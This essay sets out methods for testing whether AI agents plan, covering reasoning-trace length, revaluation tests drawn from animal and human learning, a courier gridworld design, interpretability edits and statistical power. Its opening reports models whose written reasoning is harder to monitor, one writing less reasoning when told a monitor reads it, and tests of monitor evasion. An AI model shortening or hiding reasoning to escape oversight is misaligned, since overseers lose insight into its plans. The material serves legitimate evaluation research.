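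A model with a short trace can also plan as much as one with a long trace. Some newer models write less, and developers acknowledge that these models' reasoning has become harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman collected developers' statements up to October 2026. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning, and described the set of tasks the model can do without written reasoning as "greatly expanded". Google found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models.

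In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning text from four models on 80 competition mathematics problems. They turned each text into a tree. The tree's depth is the furthest solution stage the text reaches, and its width is the largest number of entries at one stage. The table gives medians.

| Model | Width | Depth | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 11 | 27 |
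| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 11 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 12 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.5 | 13 | 136 |

Astra's trees had a fifth as many entries as Claude Sonnet 5's but were nearly as deep. Astra tried fewer alternatives and left out small steps. In one chemistry problem, it wrote 48 + 18 + 36 = 102 without showing where the three numbers came from, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 worked them out in writing. Depth here means the number of stages in a solution, not lookahead depth. Luo and colleagues caution that the text they studied may differ from the models' internal reasoning.

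Terse traces are harder for other models to use. When Luo and colleagues gave Astra's traces to weaker models, some answered wrongly even when the trace contained the right answer. A language model that extracts search trees could have similar trouble and underestimate how much a terse model searched. The evaluator should check the extraction by hand on traces from the model being tested.

The length of a trace can also depend on the wording of the prompt. OpenAI, quoted in Gizmodo, found that Astra can write disproportionately less reasoning when told that a monitor will read it. An evaluator should therefore mention monitoring in every condition or in none. A short trace is not evidence that a model is hiding a plan. OpenAI has seen no sign of Astra concealing reasoning inside ordinary text, and its evidence that the model can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to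 do so.

Suppose two couriers each choose the right corridor in 285 of 300 runs. One writes a page about the three corridors, and the other writes only "left". The second courier's trace contains no search that the evaluator could extract or delete, so the evaluator has to compare the two by moving the wall further away and seeing when each begins to fail.

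## Change the goal or the route and see whether the agent adapts

A courier that copes with a distant wall may still be using a cached policy that fits the maps it knows. On a familiar task, a cached policy and planning produce the same actions, so success doesn't show which one the agent used. Similarly, a commuter who takes the same road every morning may have compared the routes today or may be repeating what worked yesterday. We can find out which by watching what the commuter does when the road closes or the office moves.

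### Rats, levers and habits

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested AI agents. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic experiment, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and checks whether it still presses. No food arrives during the test, so the rat can't learn from eating it that pressing is now less worthwhile. The rat will press less if it considers what pressing leads to, but will carry on if it is acting out of habit.

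Rats do both, depending partly on practice. They tend to press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. An agent might likewise plan on its first few attempts at a task and stop planning once it has a routine, so an evaluator should test it at both stages.

A full rat might also press less because it is sluggish. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version that controls for this. The rat learns to press two levers for food pellets of different flavours, and the experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness. Sluggishness would reduce pressing on both levers, but the rat will favour the lever for the other flavour only if it knows which lever gives which flavour.

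### Change the reward, then change the route

Even the two-lever test doesn't establish planning. A rat could have stored a forecast of where each action leads and combined it with what it now thinks of the food. This kind of forecast is called a successor representation. For each situation s, it stores M(s, s′), the number of times the learner expects to visit each later situation s′, usually with distant visits counting for less. The value of s is then

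V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where R(s′) is the current reward at s′. The learner can adapt to a new reward at once, because it only has to put the new R into the sum. If the routes change, M is out of date, and the learner has to experience the new routes from the start to correct it.

Carvalho and colleagues review an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues (2017) that separates these learners. It used sequences of pictures, but we can think of them as doors, halls and rooms. The left door leads through a red hall to room A, which pays $10. The right door leads through a blue hall to room B, which pays $1. People learned both routes and then saw one of two changes:

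- In reward revaluation, the rooms swapped payments, so room A paid $1 and room B paid $10.
- In transition revaluation, the halls swapped rooms, so the red hall led to room B and the blue hall to room A.

People experienced the change by starting in the halls, never at the doors. They then had to choose a door, and the right door was now better in both conditions. If we ignore discounting, the learners value the doors as follows:

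| Learner | Left and right doors after the reward change | Left and right doors after the route change |
|---|---|---|
| Habit learner | $10 and $1, picks left | $10 and $1, picks left |
| Successor-representation learner | $1 and $10, picks right | $10 and $1, picks left |
| Planner | $1 and $10, picks right | $1 and $10, picks right |

The habit learner stored a value for each door and has not returned to the doors to update those values. The successor-representation learner still predicts that the left door leads to room A, which causes errors only if the route changes.

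People adapted to both changes, but did significantly better after the reward change. A mixture of planning and habit can't explain the difference. Someone who weighted planning and habit equally would value both doors at $5.50 after either change. Someone who weighted planning and a successor representation equally would value the doors at $1 and $10 after the reward change but at $5.50 each after the route change, which is closer to what people did.

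Slower learning about routes than about rewards can't fully explain why people adapt worse when a route changes. The researchers let people choose their own way and then put a large reward somewhere they had learned to avoid. The routes stayed the same, but a forecast built from a person's own choices would barely include the avoided place. People did about as badly as they did after a route change.

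### The two-step task

A revaluation experiment provides one informative choice each time something is changed. The task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) provides one on almost every trial. A person first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to room a on 70% of trials and to room b on the rest, and option B does the reverse. In each room the person makes another choice, which may pay money, and the chances of payment change slowly over the trials.

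Trials are informative when a rare transition leads to a reward. Suppose both rooms are worth 0.5, and the person picks A, lands in room b and wins. The win raises the estimate for room b to 0.6. A habit learner credits option A with the win and picks it again. A planner works out that A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so it switches to B.

The 17 people in the study showed both patterns. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two rules to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% for habit and 39% for planning.

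However, a learner can switch to B without planning. A successor-representation learner that has stored the 70% and 30% gets the same 0.53 and 0.57. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains how such a learner can make choices that look planned using much the same computations as a habit learner. Akam and colleagues found that the choices of an even simpler learner also look planned under the usual analysis. This learner stores rules such as "after a win in room b, choose B" and never works out where B leads.

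*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a way to prevent a stored rule from producing the same choices as planning. The experimenters occasionally reverse which transitions are common. After a reversal, a win in room b is a reason to choose A, so the stored rule gives the wrong answer.

The score on the original task doesn't show whether an agent plans. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a habit learner won on 55.8% of trials and a planner on 55.7%, while choosing at random won on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found that planning brought no benefit. In Akam and colleagues' simpler version, which has more predictable transitions and larger differences between the rooms, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the habit learner on 59.4%. But the simpler version also made a pure habit learner look like a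 planner under the standard analysis, until the researchers corrected for how good its choices already were.

### Give the courier a habit and then break it

The courier normally gets a new map in every run, so it has no habitual route. The evaluator can create one by running the courier 20 times on a single map and keeping those runs in its history. In a few of them, the evaluator should send the courier down the other corridors so that it sees where they end. The next run uses the same map with one change. The evaluator draws a new practice map for each test, so that the usual corridor is on the left in only some of them.

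An evaluator can usefully change the task in three ways. The first is to move the depot to the end of a corridor that used to be a dead end. The second is to block the usual route. The agent practises on a map where two corridors reach the depot, one in 20 moves and the other in 26, and the evaluator then puts a wall near the end of the shorter one. The third is to change only the last step. Two corridors end on either side of the depot, with a wall between the depot and one of them, and the evaluator moves that wall to the depot's other side. The first 19 moves along each corridor stay the same.

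| Change | Habit learner's first choice | Successor-representation learner's first choice | Planner's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the depot | Usual corridor | New corridor | New corridor |
| Block the usual corridor | Usual corridor | Usual corridor | Longer corridor |
| Change only the last step | Usual corridor | Usual corridor | New corridor |

Changing the last step is the strictest of the three, because the right first move depends on what lies 20 moves away, while everything near the courier looks the same. The corridors should wind so that their ends are in a different order from their entrances. Otherwise the courier could match the open end to an entrance by position, without tracing the route.

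Only the agent's first choice after a change tests whether it plans. A habit learner that hits a wall once can also learn to go elsewhere, so a score averaged over ten later runs would mix planning with learning from failure.

The evaluator also has to decide how the courier learns about the change. Giving the courier a complete new map tests whether it consults the map when it already has a routine. In a harder version, based on the experiment with the doors, the courier keeps the old map, walks only the last few moves of each corridor, and then returns to the start. It must now combine what it saw at the far end with what it knows about the way there.

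#### Controls for surprise and length

An agent may change its first move just because something looks different. The most important control is therefore a change that should not affect the first move, such as moving a wall within a corridor that is a dead end both before and after the change.

The control change should also be as surprising as the real one, so it should alter the same number of squares, at about the same distance from the start, and come with the same announcement. The two prompts should be equally long, because the placebo plans showed that extra text alone can affect a choice.

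With 300 runs of each kind, three simple couriers would give these results when the last step changes:

| Courier | Takes the new corridor after a change that matters | Keeps the usual corridor after a change that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its habit | 0 | 300 |
| Avoids the usual corridor whenever the map looks different | 150 | 0 |
| Traces the corridors | 300 | 300 |

Suppose a real model takes the new corridor in 210 runs after the change that matters. In the control runs, it leaves the usual corridor 30 times, taking each of the other two 15 times. About 15 of its 210 correct choices could therefore be reactions to novelty, and the other 195 need another explanation. If the model mostly took the usual corridor in its 90 wrong choices, it was probably following its habit, and if it often took the third corridor, it probably misread the map.

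### What tests on language models have found

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave the two-step task to 35 language models of the GPT-4 and Claude 2 generation. Larger models showed more of the pattern expected of a planner, and GPT-4 showed more of it than people did. Asking five of the models to reason step by step strengthened the pattern by 65%, and asking them to consider the general principles first strengthened it by 119%.

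These results are now mainly of historical interest. They suggest that the better models did more than repeat whichever action had just been rewarded, but they can't rule out a successor representation or a stored rule about wins and rooms. The task requires looking only one transition ahead, and it had been in the psychology literature for over a decade, so a model might have recognized it.

#### Tools that silently stop working

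*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted a different psychological test, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. An agent handled scheduling requests with three groups of interchangeable tools, and only one group worked at any time. Partway through the session, that group stopped working and another started. The tool descriptions stayed the same, so the agent could learn of the change only when its calls failed.

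Ye saved each session just before a change and continued it in three ways. The working group switched to one that had worked earlier, switched to one that had never worked, or stayed the same. The last of these is a good control, because both copies of the agent have the same history. Here are the results for four models, with 16 runs each, when the working group stayed the same and when it switched to one that had never worked:

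| Model | Turns completed, no change | Turns completed, after the change | Calls to the working group, no change | Calls to the working group, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 52% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 86% | 40% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 40% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 70% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 completed the most turns after the change, but largely because it spread its calls across the groups, calling all three on about half of those turns. A script that called every group on every turn, along with the supporting tools each request needs, would complete every turn without adapting. Evaluators should therefore report the share of calls alongside completion, as Ye does.

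Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Ye measured accuracy by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the working group after each possible change. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. The other two models barely improved.

An agent can pass this test by following the instruction, without looking ahead. The test can therefore distinguish an agent stuck in a routine from one that responds to failure, but an agent that simply switches after a failure would pass just as one that plans would. To test planning, the evaluator would have to tell the agent about the change before it acts and make the first call irreversible.

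#### A gridworld with a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-OSS-20B navigated to a goal on a fully visible grid. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Walls had a larger effect than grid size, with accuracy falling from 100% on open grids to 67% in mazes with no loops.

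The researchers also reflected and rotated the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes made no significant difference, which suggests that the model hadn't just learned to favour certain directions or layouts. But they wouldn't affect a greedy rule that always moves towards the goal either, and that rule would make no mistakes on an open grid. The maze results are more relevant to planning, but they average over many moves along corridors, where there is little to decide. Scoring only the moves at junctions would be a clearer test.

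A key had more effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. On another grid, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67% of runs. This may be a habit learned from games, where keys are usually worth having. The 67% should be compared with how often the model takes the same route when there is no key on it, which may not be half the time.

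Removing the door is a kind of revaluation test, because the key loses its value but looks the same. It shows that the model usually takes the key's purpose into account. It doesn't show how the model chose its route, and the model could write out its reasoning before each move.

### Look inside the network

A habit learner, a successor-representation learner and a planner can make the same choice, but they compute it differently. If an evaluator can find the plan inside the network and change it, the agent's next actions will show whether it was using that plan.

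#### Redirecting the Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues did this with their Sokoban network. They trained simple classifiers to read two predictions for each square of the board from the network's activity: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if ever. The classifiers did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, so they were reading information the network had computed. Together, the predictions formed routes across the board.

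The researchers then built levels that could be solved by a short route or a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. At each step, they added the internal signal for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added a signal pointing into the long route until the agent entered it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Edit to the final layer | Success with the signals the classifiers had found | Success with random signals of similar strength |
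|---|---|---|
| Send the agent the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Send a box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The signal at the entrance might have directly caused the agent's first move. But the agent then had to follow the long route and finish the level, and in the examples the researchers show, the rest of its internal plan changed to match.

An agent that only stored a response to each position wouldn't need to develop a route over time. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, its internal plan predicted its later actions more accurately. In some examples, the agent planned a direct route for a box, found it blocked and replaced it with a longer one. The researchers also showed it planning on boards where walls appeared or disappeared, which applies the blocked-route test to the agent's internal plan. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker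 than the evidence that the plans guide its actions, because it comes mostly from examples like these.

#### Maps and plans inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues looked for similar structures in GPT-OSS-20B. Using the model's activity before it began its written reasoning, a classifier correctly identified about 75% of the squares on the grid. The classifier usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the recovered one, so some errors may have come from an inaccurate internal map rather than poor planning. However, the 58% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because in open space two of the four possible moves are often optimal.

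Another classifier predicted the next ten moves. Before the written reasoning, it got the next move right 42% of the time and all of the next five right 7% of the time. After the reasoning, it got the next move right 66% of the time but did worse on sequences of five or more. Random guessing would get five moves right 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because routes often run straight.

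These results show that the model's activity contains an internal map, but not that the model uses it. When the researchers replaced activity to move the agent or the goal on the map, the model's choice of action changed only if they did so in every layer at once. Editing single layers at the positions where they had read the map had no effect. So the evidence that this model acts on an internal plan is much weaker than the evidence for the Sokoban network.

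#### Criteria for planning a word

Researchers have made more progress with plans for words, where they can specify the goal exactly. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning has two parts. The plan must cause the model to produce the planned word, which they call forward planning, and shape the words leading up to that word, which they call backward planning.

On the "a" or "an" task, the two smallest Qwen-3 models tested always predicted "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably predicted "an" when the coming word required it. When the researchers amplified the features for the coming word fivefold, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters corrected many of their mistakes. These models evidently had part of the mechanism, but its effect was too weak. Amplifying random features didn't help. This control is comparable to changing a task in a way that shouldn't affect an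 agent's first action.

Rhyming couplets gave a different result. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and when the researchers replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, it switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But the words before the rhyme didn't suit the new ending any better than the original words had, so there was little sign of backward planning. The model seems to have kept track of the rhyme sound without choosing the earlier words to fit it.

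Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set similar criteria and applied them to the small model Gemma-2-2B. A feature counts as a plan if it promotes a later word, and if suppressing it early removes that word, changes the next word and changes at least one word between the two. If the feature matters only immediately before the word appears, the model counts as improvising.

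In one task, the model had to write a program that sorted pairs by their second element. When it chose a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" that it would write eight tokens later to select that element. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma and never wrote the "1". On other programming tasks the model improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising within one task. Earlier researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a particular rhyme from the end of the previous line, but this model improvised the same rhyme.

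Nainani and colleagues leave some cases undecided. If the later word is already in the prompt, the feature may be active because the model is reading the word rather than planning to write it. If suppressing the feature produces nonsense, the word may have disappeared only because the output was damaged. The word can also disappear by accident when the text still makes sense, because once the bracket closes there is no place for a "1". Suppressing an unrelated feature equally strongly would help show whether the effect depends on the plan.

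An evaluator with access to the courier's network could combine these methods. The evaluator would edit the network's internal record of which corridor is open at move 20, without changing the prompt, and check whether the courier's first choice changes to match. An equally large edit to the record of an irrelevant wall should not change that choice.

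## Combine the tests and decide what the result supports

An evaluator can run the main tests in every combination to see how their results depend on each other, for example whether a scaffold still helps once the model can write out its reasoning. Running the earlier tests one at a time doesn't show this.

### One crossed design

The design for the courier task varies four things, each with two settings:

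- The reasoning trace is on or off.
- The scaffold is bare or route-checking. The bare one only moves the courier. The route-checking one traces the corridor the model names before the door locks, and asks it to choose again if the corridor is a dead end.
- The model chooses the corridor, or the prompt names the right one.
- The walls across the wrong corridors stand at move 20, so that the choice needs lookahead, or at move 1, so that it needs almost none.

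This gives 16 conditions. The evaluator runs the same 300 maps once in each condition, changing only the position of the walls. When the model chooses for itself, the prompt contains a content-free sentence as long as the plan. The evaluator also logs the first corridor and follows the checklist for no-trace runs.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) has the closest published design. Its coding agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. The researchers tried 432 configurations five times on each of four tasks. They varied the model's size, its reasoning, its time limit, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer, and how much information it received at the start, from nothing extra to a full recipe. In the main experiment, the starting information had the largest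 effect on all three tasks where they could rank the effects.

That doesn't show the agents planned badly without a recipe, because the recipe also contained facts about the software. A planning test should give the agent only the decision. It also needs a matched task that doesn't require lookahead, to show whether the plan helps most where planning is necessary. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, a real plan beat a shuffled one by 13.0 points on the more complex retail tasks and by 2.1 points on the simpler ones. But the researchers sorted the tasks by number of actions and tools, so the complex ones may have been longer without needing more lookahead.

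### The courier's results

Here are invented results for the new model with the walls at move 20. The last column is the delivery rate when the model chooses the corridor, divided by the rate when it is told which corridor to use. With the route-checking scaffold, a "right choice" means the courier finally enters the right corridor.

| Trace | Scaffold | Delivers when it chooses | Delivers when told | Right choices |
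|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Bare | 72% | 96% | 75% |
| Off | Bare | 28% | 84% | 33% |
| Off | Route-checking | 80% | 84% | 95% |
| On | Route-checking | 94% | 96% | 98% |

With neither a trace nor a route check, the model chooses correctly a third of the time, as it would by guessing. Suppose that with the walls at move 1, the same stripped-down model delivers 82% of parcels when it chooses the route and 84% when it is told the route. It then chooses correctly 98% of the time (82/84), so it can read the map and answer in the required format. It fails only when it has to look far ahead. On these data, the planning therefore happens in the trace or the scaffold. The margin of error on the 33% is about 6 points, so the model might still work out the route without writing anything down in up to 9% of runs.

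Writing a trace raises the share of right choices from 33% to 75%, though we can tell whether the trace's content drives the choice only by editing it. Without a trace, the route check raises the share to 95%. Since the model is only guessing without a trace, the scaffold must be doing the planning. With both, the share is 98%, but we can't tell how much each contributed, because the trace and the scaffold may both have found the route. A log of the scaffold's rejections would help separate their effects. If the scaffold rejected the model's first answer in 75 of 300 runs, the model's own answers were right 75% of the time and the scaffold corrected nearly all the rest.

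When the courier is told what to choose, its delivery rates are the same under both scaffolds, as they should be if the route check affects only the choice. Without a trace, these rates fall from 96% to 84%, so the trace also helps the courier walk. The fall from 72% to 28% therefore reflects both worse walking and worse choices. If only its walking had got worse, the courier would have delivered 75% × 84% = 63%, so worse walking accounts for about 9 of the 44 points and worse choices for the other 35.

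### How many runs the comparison needs

The differences in the table are large, but many real ones are smaller. Suppose an evaluator wants to tell a success rate of 60% from one of 70%. A common standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p is their average, each condition needs

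n = (1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs, which comes to about 356. With 300 runs, the power is about 73%. An interaction, where one component's effect depends on another, needs more. To detect a 10-point difference between two effects, the evaluator needs roughly twice as many runs in each of four conditions. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, does the two-condition calculation and also corrects for making many comparisons at once.

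Repeated runs of one task are not independent, because a map that is hard in one run is usually hard in the others. If each task has m runs and the correlation between runs of the same task is ρ, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with the same number of independent runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each GAIA question and found correlations between 0.304 and 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty. With correlations in that range, 300 runs, ten on each of 30 maps, would estimate the average score only as precisely as 38 to 80 independent runs.

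The same problem affected *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of code editing with 13 runs per task. Correlation between runs of the same task multiplied the variance by 2.4 to 12.4, so the study's statistical power depended on its 36 tasks rather than the number of runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent.

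Adding tasks is therefore usually better than repeating them. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 400 runs split evenly across 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs split evenly across ten tasks, if the variance between tasks is five times the variance between repeated runs. Repeats become useful when the evaluator runs out of tasks, which shouldn't happen if a program generates new maps.

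Using the same maps in every condition also helps, because differences in difficulty between maps largely cancel out. Suppose the better condition succeeds alone on 15% of maps, the worse one succeeds alone on 5%, and both succeed or both fail on the rest. The difference is still 10 points, but about 155 maps are now enough. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for such pairs, which uses only the maps where the two conditions disagree.

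Pairing doesn't remove the randomness between runs, which can be large. Wiedmann and colleagues attribute about 54% of the variance in scores to differences between repeated runs of the same configuration, counting only runs that made a genuine attempt at the task.

A small crossed experiment can produce patterns by chance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three models under three harnesses on 100 coding tasks, with two runs per task. They compared each pair of models under each pair of harnesses, and in six of the nine comparisons, changing the harness changed which model scored higher. But the models were never more than 5 points apart under the same harness, and the margin of error for such a difference would be about 10 points even if all the runs were independent. Comparing the models task by task might reduce that margin, but most of the reversals could still be due to chance. The harness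 effect is more convincing, because the fullest harness beat the minimal one by 8.5 to 13 points with every model.

### An interaction can depend on the scale

In the courier's results, the route check raises deliveries by 52 points without a trace and by 22 points with one. The 30-point difference has a margin of error of about 9, so this looks like a clear interaction.

Statisticians often compare success rates by their odds (successes divided by failures) or by the logarithm of the odds. Without a trace, the route check changes the odds from 84:216 to 240:60, a tenfold increase. With a trace, it changes them from 216:84 to 282:18, a sixfold increase. The difference between these increases is within sampling error. In the same 1,200 runs, the interaction is therefore large in percentage points but not detectable in log-odds.

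In an example from *Discourse on measurement*, two treatments each change memory strength by a fixed amount but seem to interact when researchers measure how much people recall, because recall doesn't rise in a straight line with memory strength. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* notes that a change of scale can remove some interactions entirely. *Beyond Context Length* (2026), a study of how language models reason over long texts, therefore reports results in both log-odds and percentages. Its model with no interaction in log-odds still produced differences of 0.10 to 0.16 points when converted to percentages. The effect is much larger in the courier's results because the success rates range from 28% to 94%.

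A firm that counts parcels will care about percentage points, but they may not be the right scale for a claim about how the model works. The evaluator should report both scales and decide before the test which one the conclusion will use.

*Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a paper on genes and environments, points out that if a factor helps in one setting and harms in another, the reversal will appear on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Chong and colleagues found such a reversal in agents that rewrite programs for graphics processors. Writing a separate plan improved results when the planner had feedback on the current program and worsened them when it didn't. In the main experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, extra time raised the average score of the largest model and lowered the scores of the two smaller ones.

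### Floors and ceilings

A task that is too easy or too hard can hide a real difference. Suppose courier A looks at most five moves ahead and courier B looks at most twelve. Both guess when they can't see which corridor is open, and neither makes mistakes on the way.

| Position of the walls | A's expected deliveries in 300 runs | B's expected deliveries in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Move 3 | 300 | 300 |
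| Move 8 | 100 | 300 |
| Move 18 | 100 | 100 |

An evaluator who tested only move 3 or only move 18 would conclude that the agents plan equally well. More runs wouldn't correct the mistake. In simulations, *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* found that near the top or bottom of the scale, the measured difference shrinks towards zero and its confidence interval narrows. Equivalence tests then wrongly favour "no difference".

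In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, the model minimax-text failed every matched retail run, with both the real plan and a shuffled one. The estimated effect was exactly zero, with a zero-width interval, but this doesn't measure the value of a plan because the model couldn't do the task at all. The researchers left it out of their pooled result. The evaluator of the courier task can avoid such uninformative results by trying several wall positions in a pilot and keeping some where scores are well above chance and well below perfect.

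### From results to permitted claims

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose a "validity card" to record the strongest claim a benchmark supports. A claim about the model requires a scaffold that leaves the relevant decisions to the model, a scorer that distinguishes good work from bad, and a run that others can replay.

Fixing only the scaffold or only the scorer may not be enough. In the trade-data test, all seven models remained tied when the researchers improved only the scorer. When they removed the scaffold's help but kept the original scorer, Llama-3.3-70B still scored 0.523 out of 1, although none of its submitted data was correct. The models' scores separated fully only after the researchers changed both.

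The table below applies the same idea to planning, for tests where the maps are new and the scorer is valid. In every row except the top one, a greedy agent fails the test.

| Result on tasks that need lookahead | Permitted claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A greedy agent succeeds too | The agent can do these tasks | Whether any part of it plans |
| The agent succeeds, but nobody varied the scaffold or the trace | The system as a whole plans | Which part does the planning |
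| No trace: success with the route check, chance without it | The scaffold does the planning | Whether the model could plan in writing |
| Bare scaffold: success with a trace, chance without it | The model plans when it can write | Whether the content of the trace drives the choice, and whether training could bring out unwritten planning |
| Bare scaffold: success without a trace | The model chooses well without writing | Ambiguous: latent planning, a cached policy or a leaked shortcut |
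| As above, and the model adapts its first move to new routes, and edits to its internal plan redirect it | Latent planning on this task | How far ahead it can plan, and on which other tasks |
| Success only with both a trace and a route check | The combination plans | Ambiguous: the trace may find routes, or may only help the model respond to rejections |
| Failure when choosing, success when told | The choice is the main obstacle | Ambiguous without an easy version and a placebo: poor lookahead, trouble reading the map or a benefit from extra text |
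| Failure when choosing and when told | Execution limits the score | How well the model plans, unless the evaluator logged its first choice |
| Failure even with the walls at move 1 | Nothing about lookahead | Whether the format or the instructions caused the failure |
| Every condition near chance or near 100% | Nothing about differences between conditions | What a harder or easier version would show |

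The courier's results match the pattern for a model that plans when it can write. They also show that the route-checking scaffold can do the planning when the model doesn't. The evaluator can make both claims, provided the report states which condition supports each one.

### Two objections

For a firm that wants its parcels delivered, only the whole system matters. It can compare the 94% with what other couriers offer without asking which part traced the corridors. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, compare agent evaluation to motor racing. A lap time measures the car, driver, tyres and strategy together, while a test bench measures the engine. Both are useful, but a faster lap doesn't prove that the engine is better.

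Improvements to a scaffold also benefit its users. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, success on household tasks rose from 48% to 92% when the scaffold carried out each plan in a way that suited the plan's type. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, a check after each retail run rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones, for less than a cent per run. A shop might value that check highly even though it doesn't make the agent better at the task.

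But when one part changes, the firm will need to know what each part contributes. Suppose the route checker can't read a new kind of map. The courier with a trace then falls from 94% to 72%, and the one without falls from 80% to 28%. A buyer who knew only the scores with the checker would have expected a much smaller difference. The whole-system score also doesn't support an advertisement's claim that the model itself plans.

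Others may object, with some justification, that testing a model without its tools, notes or reasoning is artificial because nobody uses it that way. A model may do badly because it lacks features it learned to work with, as OpenAI argued about ARC-AGI-3. Zhu, Sun and colleagues accept that no reference harness is neutral and that a harness may suit some models better than others. The 33% therefore shows what remains after the evaluator removes two particular supports, not the model's "true" planning ability.

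The result is useful for the same reason as a wind-tunnel test, another of their comparisons. Engineers test wing sections under matched conditions to compare them, without treating the results as a guarantee of performance in other conditions. With the walls at move 1, the stripped-down courier chose correctly 98% of the time. If it had failed there too, the objection would be much stronger, because the courier might have been unable to cope with the format.

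An evaluator who still finds the condition too artificial can let the model keep its usual tools and memory, provided none of them makes the decision being tested. Safety researchers who worry about plans that monitors can't read still need the stricter condition, because it tests what a model can do without writing, even if no product runs that way.

Neither kind of result necessarily holds for another model. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated their experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had a larger effect than the information that had most affected the open-weight models.

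### What a report must disclose

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold, and Zhu, Sun and colleagues list what any agent score should come with. A report on planning needs most of both, plus some details of its own:

- The claim, and whether it concerns the model or the whole agent.
- The scaffold's prompts, tools, memory, retries and checks, with a list of which decisions it makes and which it leaves to the model.
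- The reasoning setting, the number of tokens the model produced before its choice (including hidden ones), and whether earlier reasoning stayed available.
- The exact plans and placebos, who wrote them and what the writers knew. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, nobody recorded all the information available to the author of the plans, so readers have to assume that it included nothing the agent could learn only by acting.
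- The lookahead depth and length of the tasks, how the scorer works, and the scores of the do-nothing, random, greedy and exact solvers.
- The counts for every condition, including the supplied-plan runs, with the number of tasks, the number of repeats and intervals that allow for repeated tasks.
- The versions and dates of the models and software, the limits on time and tokens, and any changes to the original plan for the test.
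- The number of runs that crashed, ran out of time or broke the rules, and how the evaluator counted them.

How a study handles failed runs can change its conclusion. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models, and a software fault stopped some of Claude Opus 4.7's runs. When those runs were counted as wrong, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 14 points on the harder questions and 13 on the easier ones. Leaving them out increased the gap on the harder questions to 28 points and reduced the gap on the easier ones to 3.

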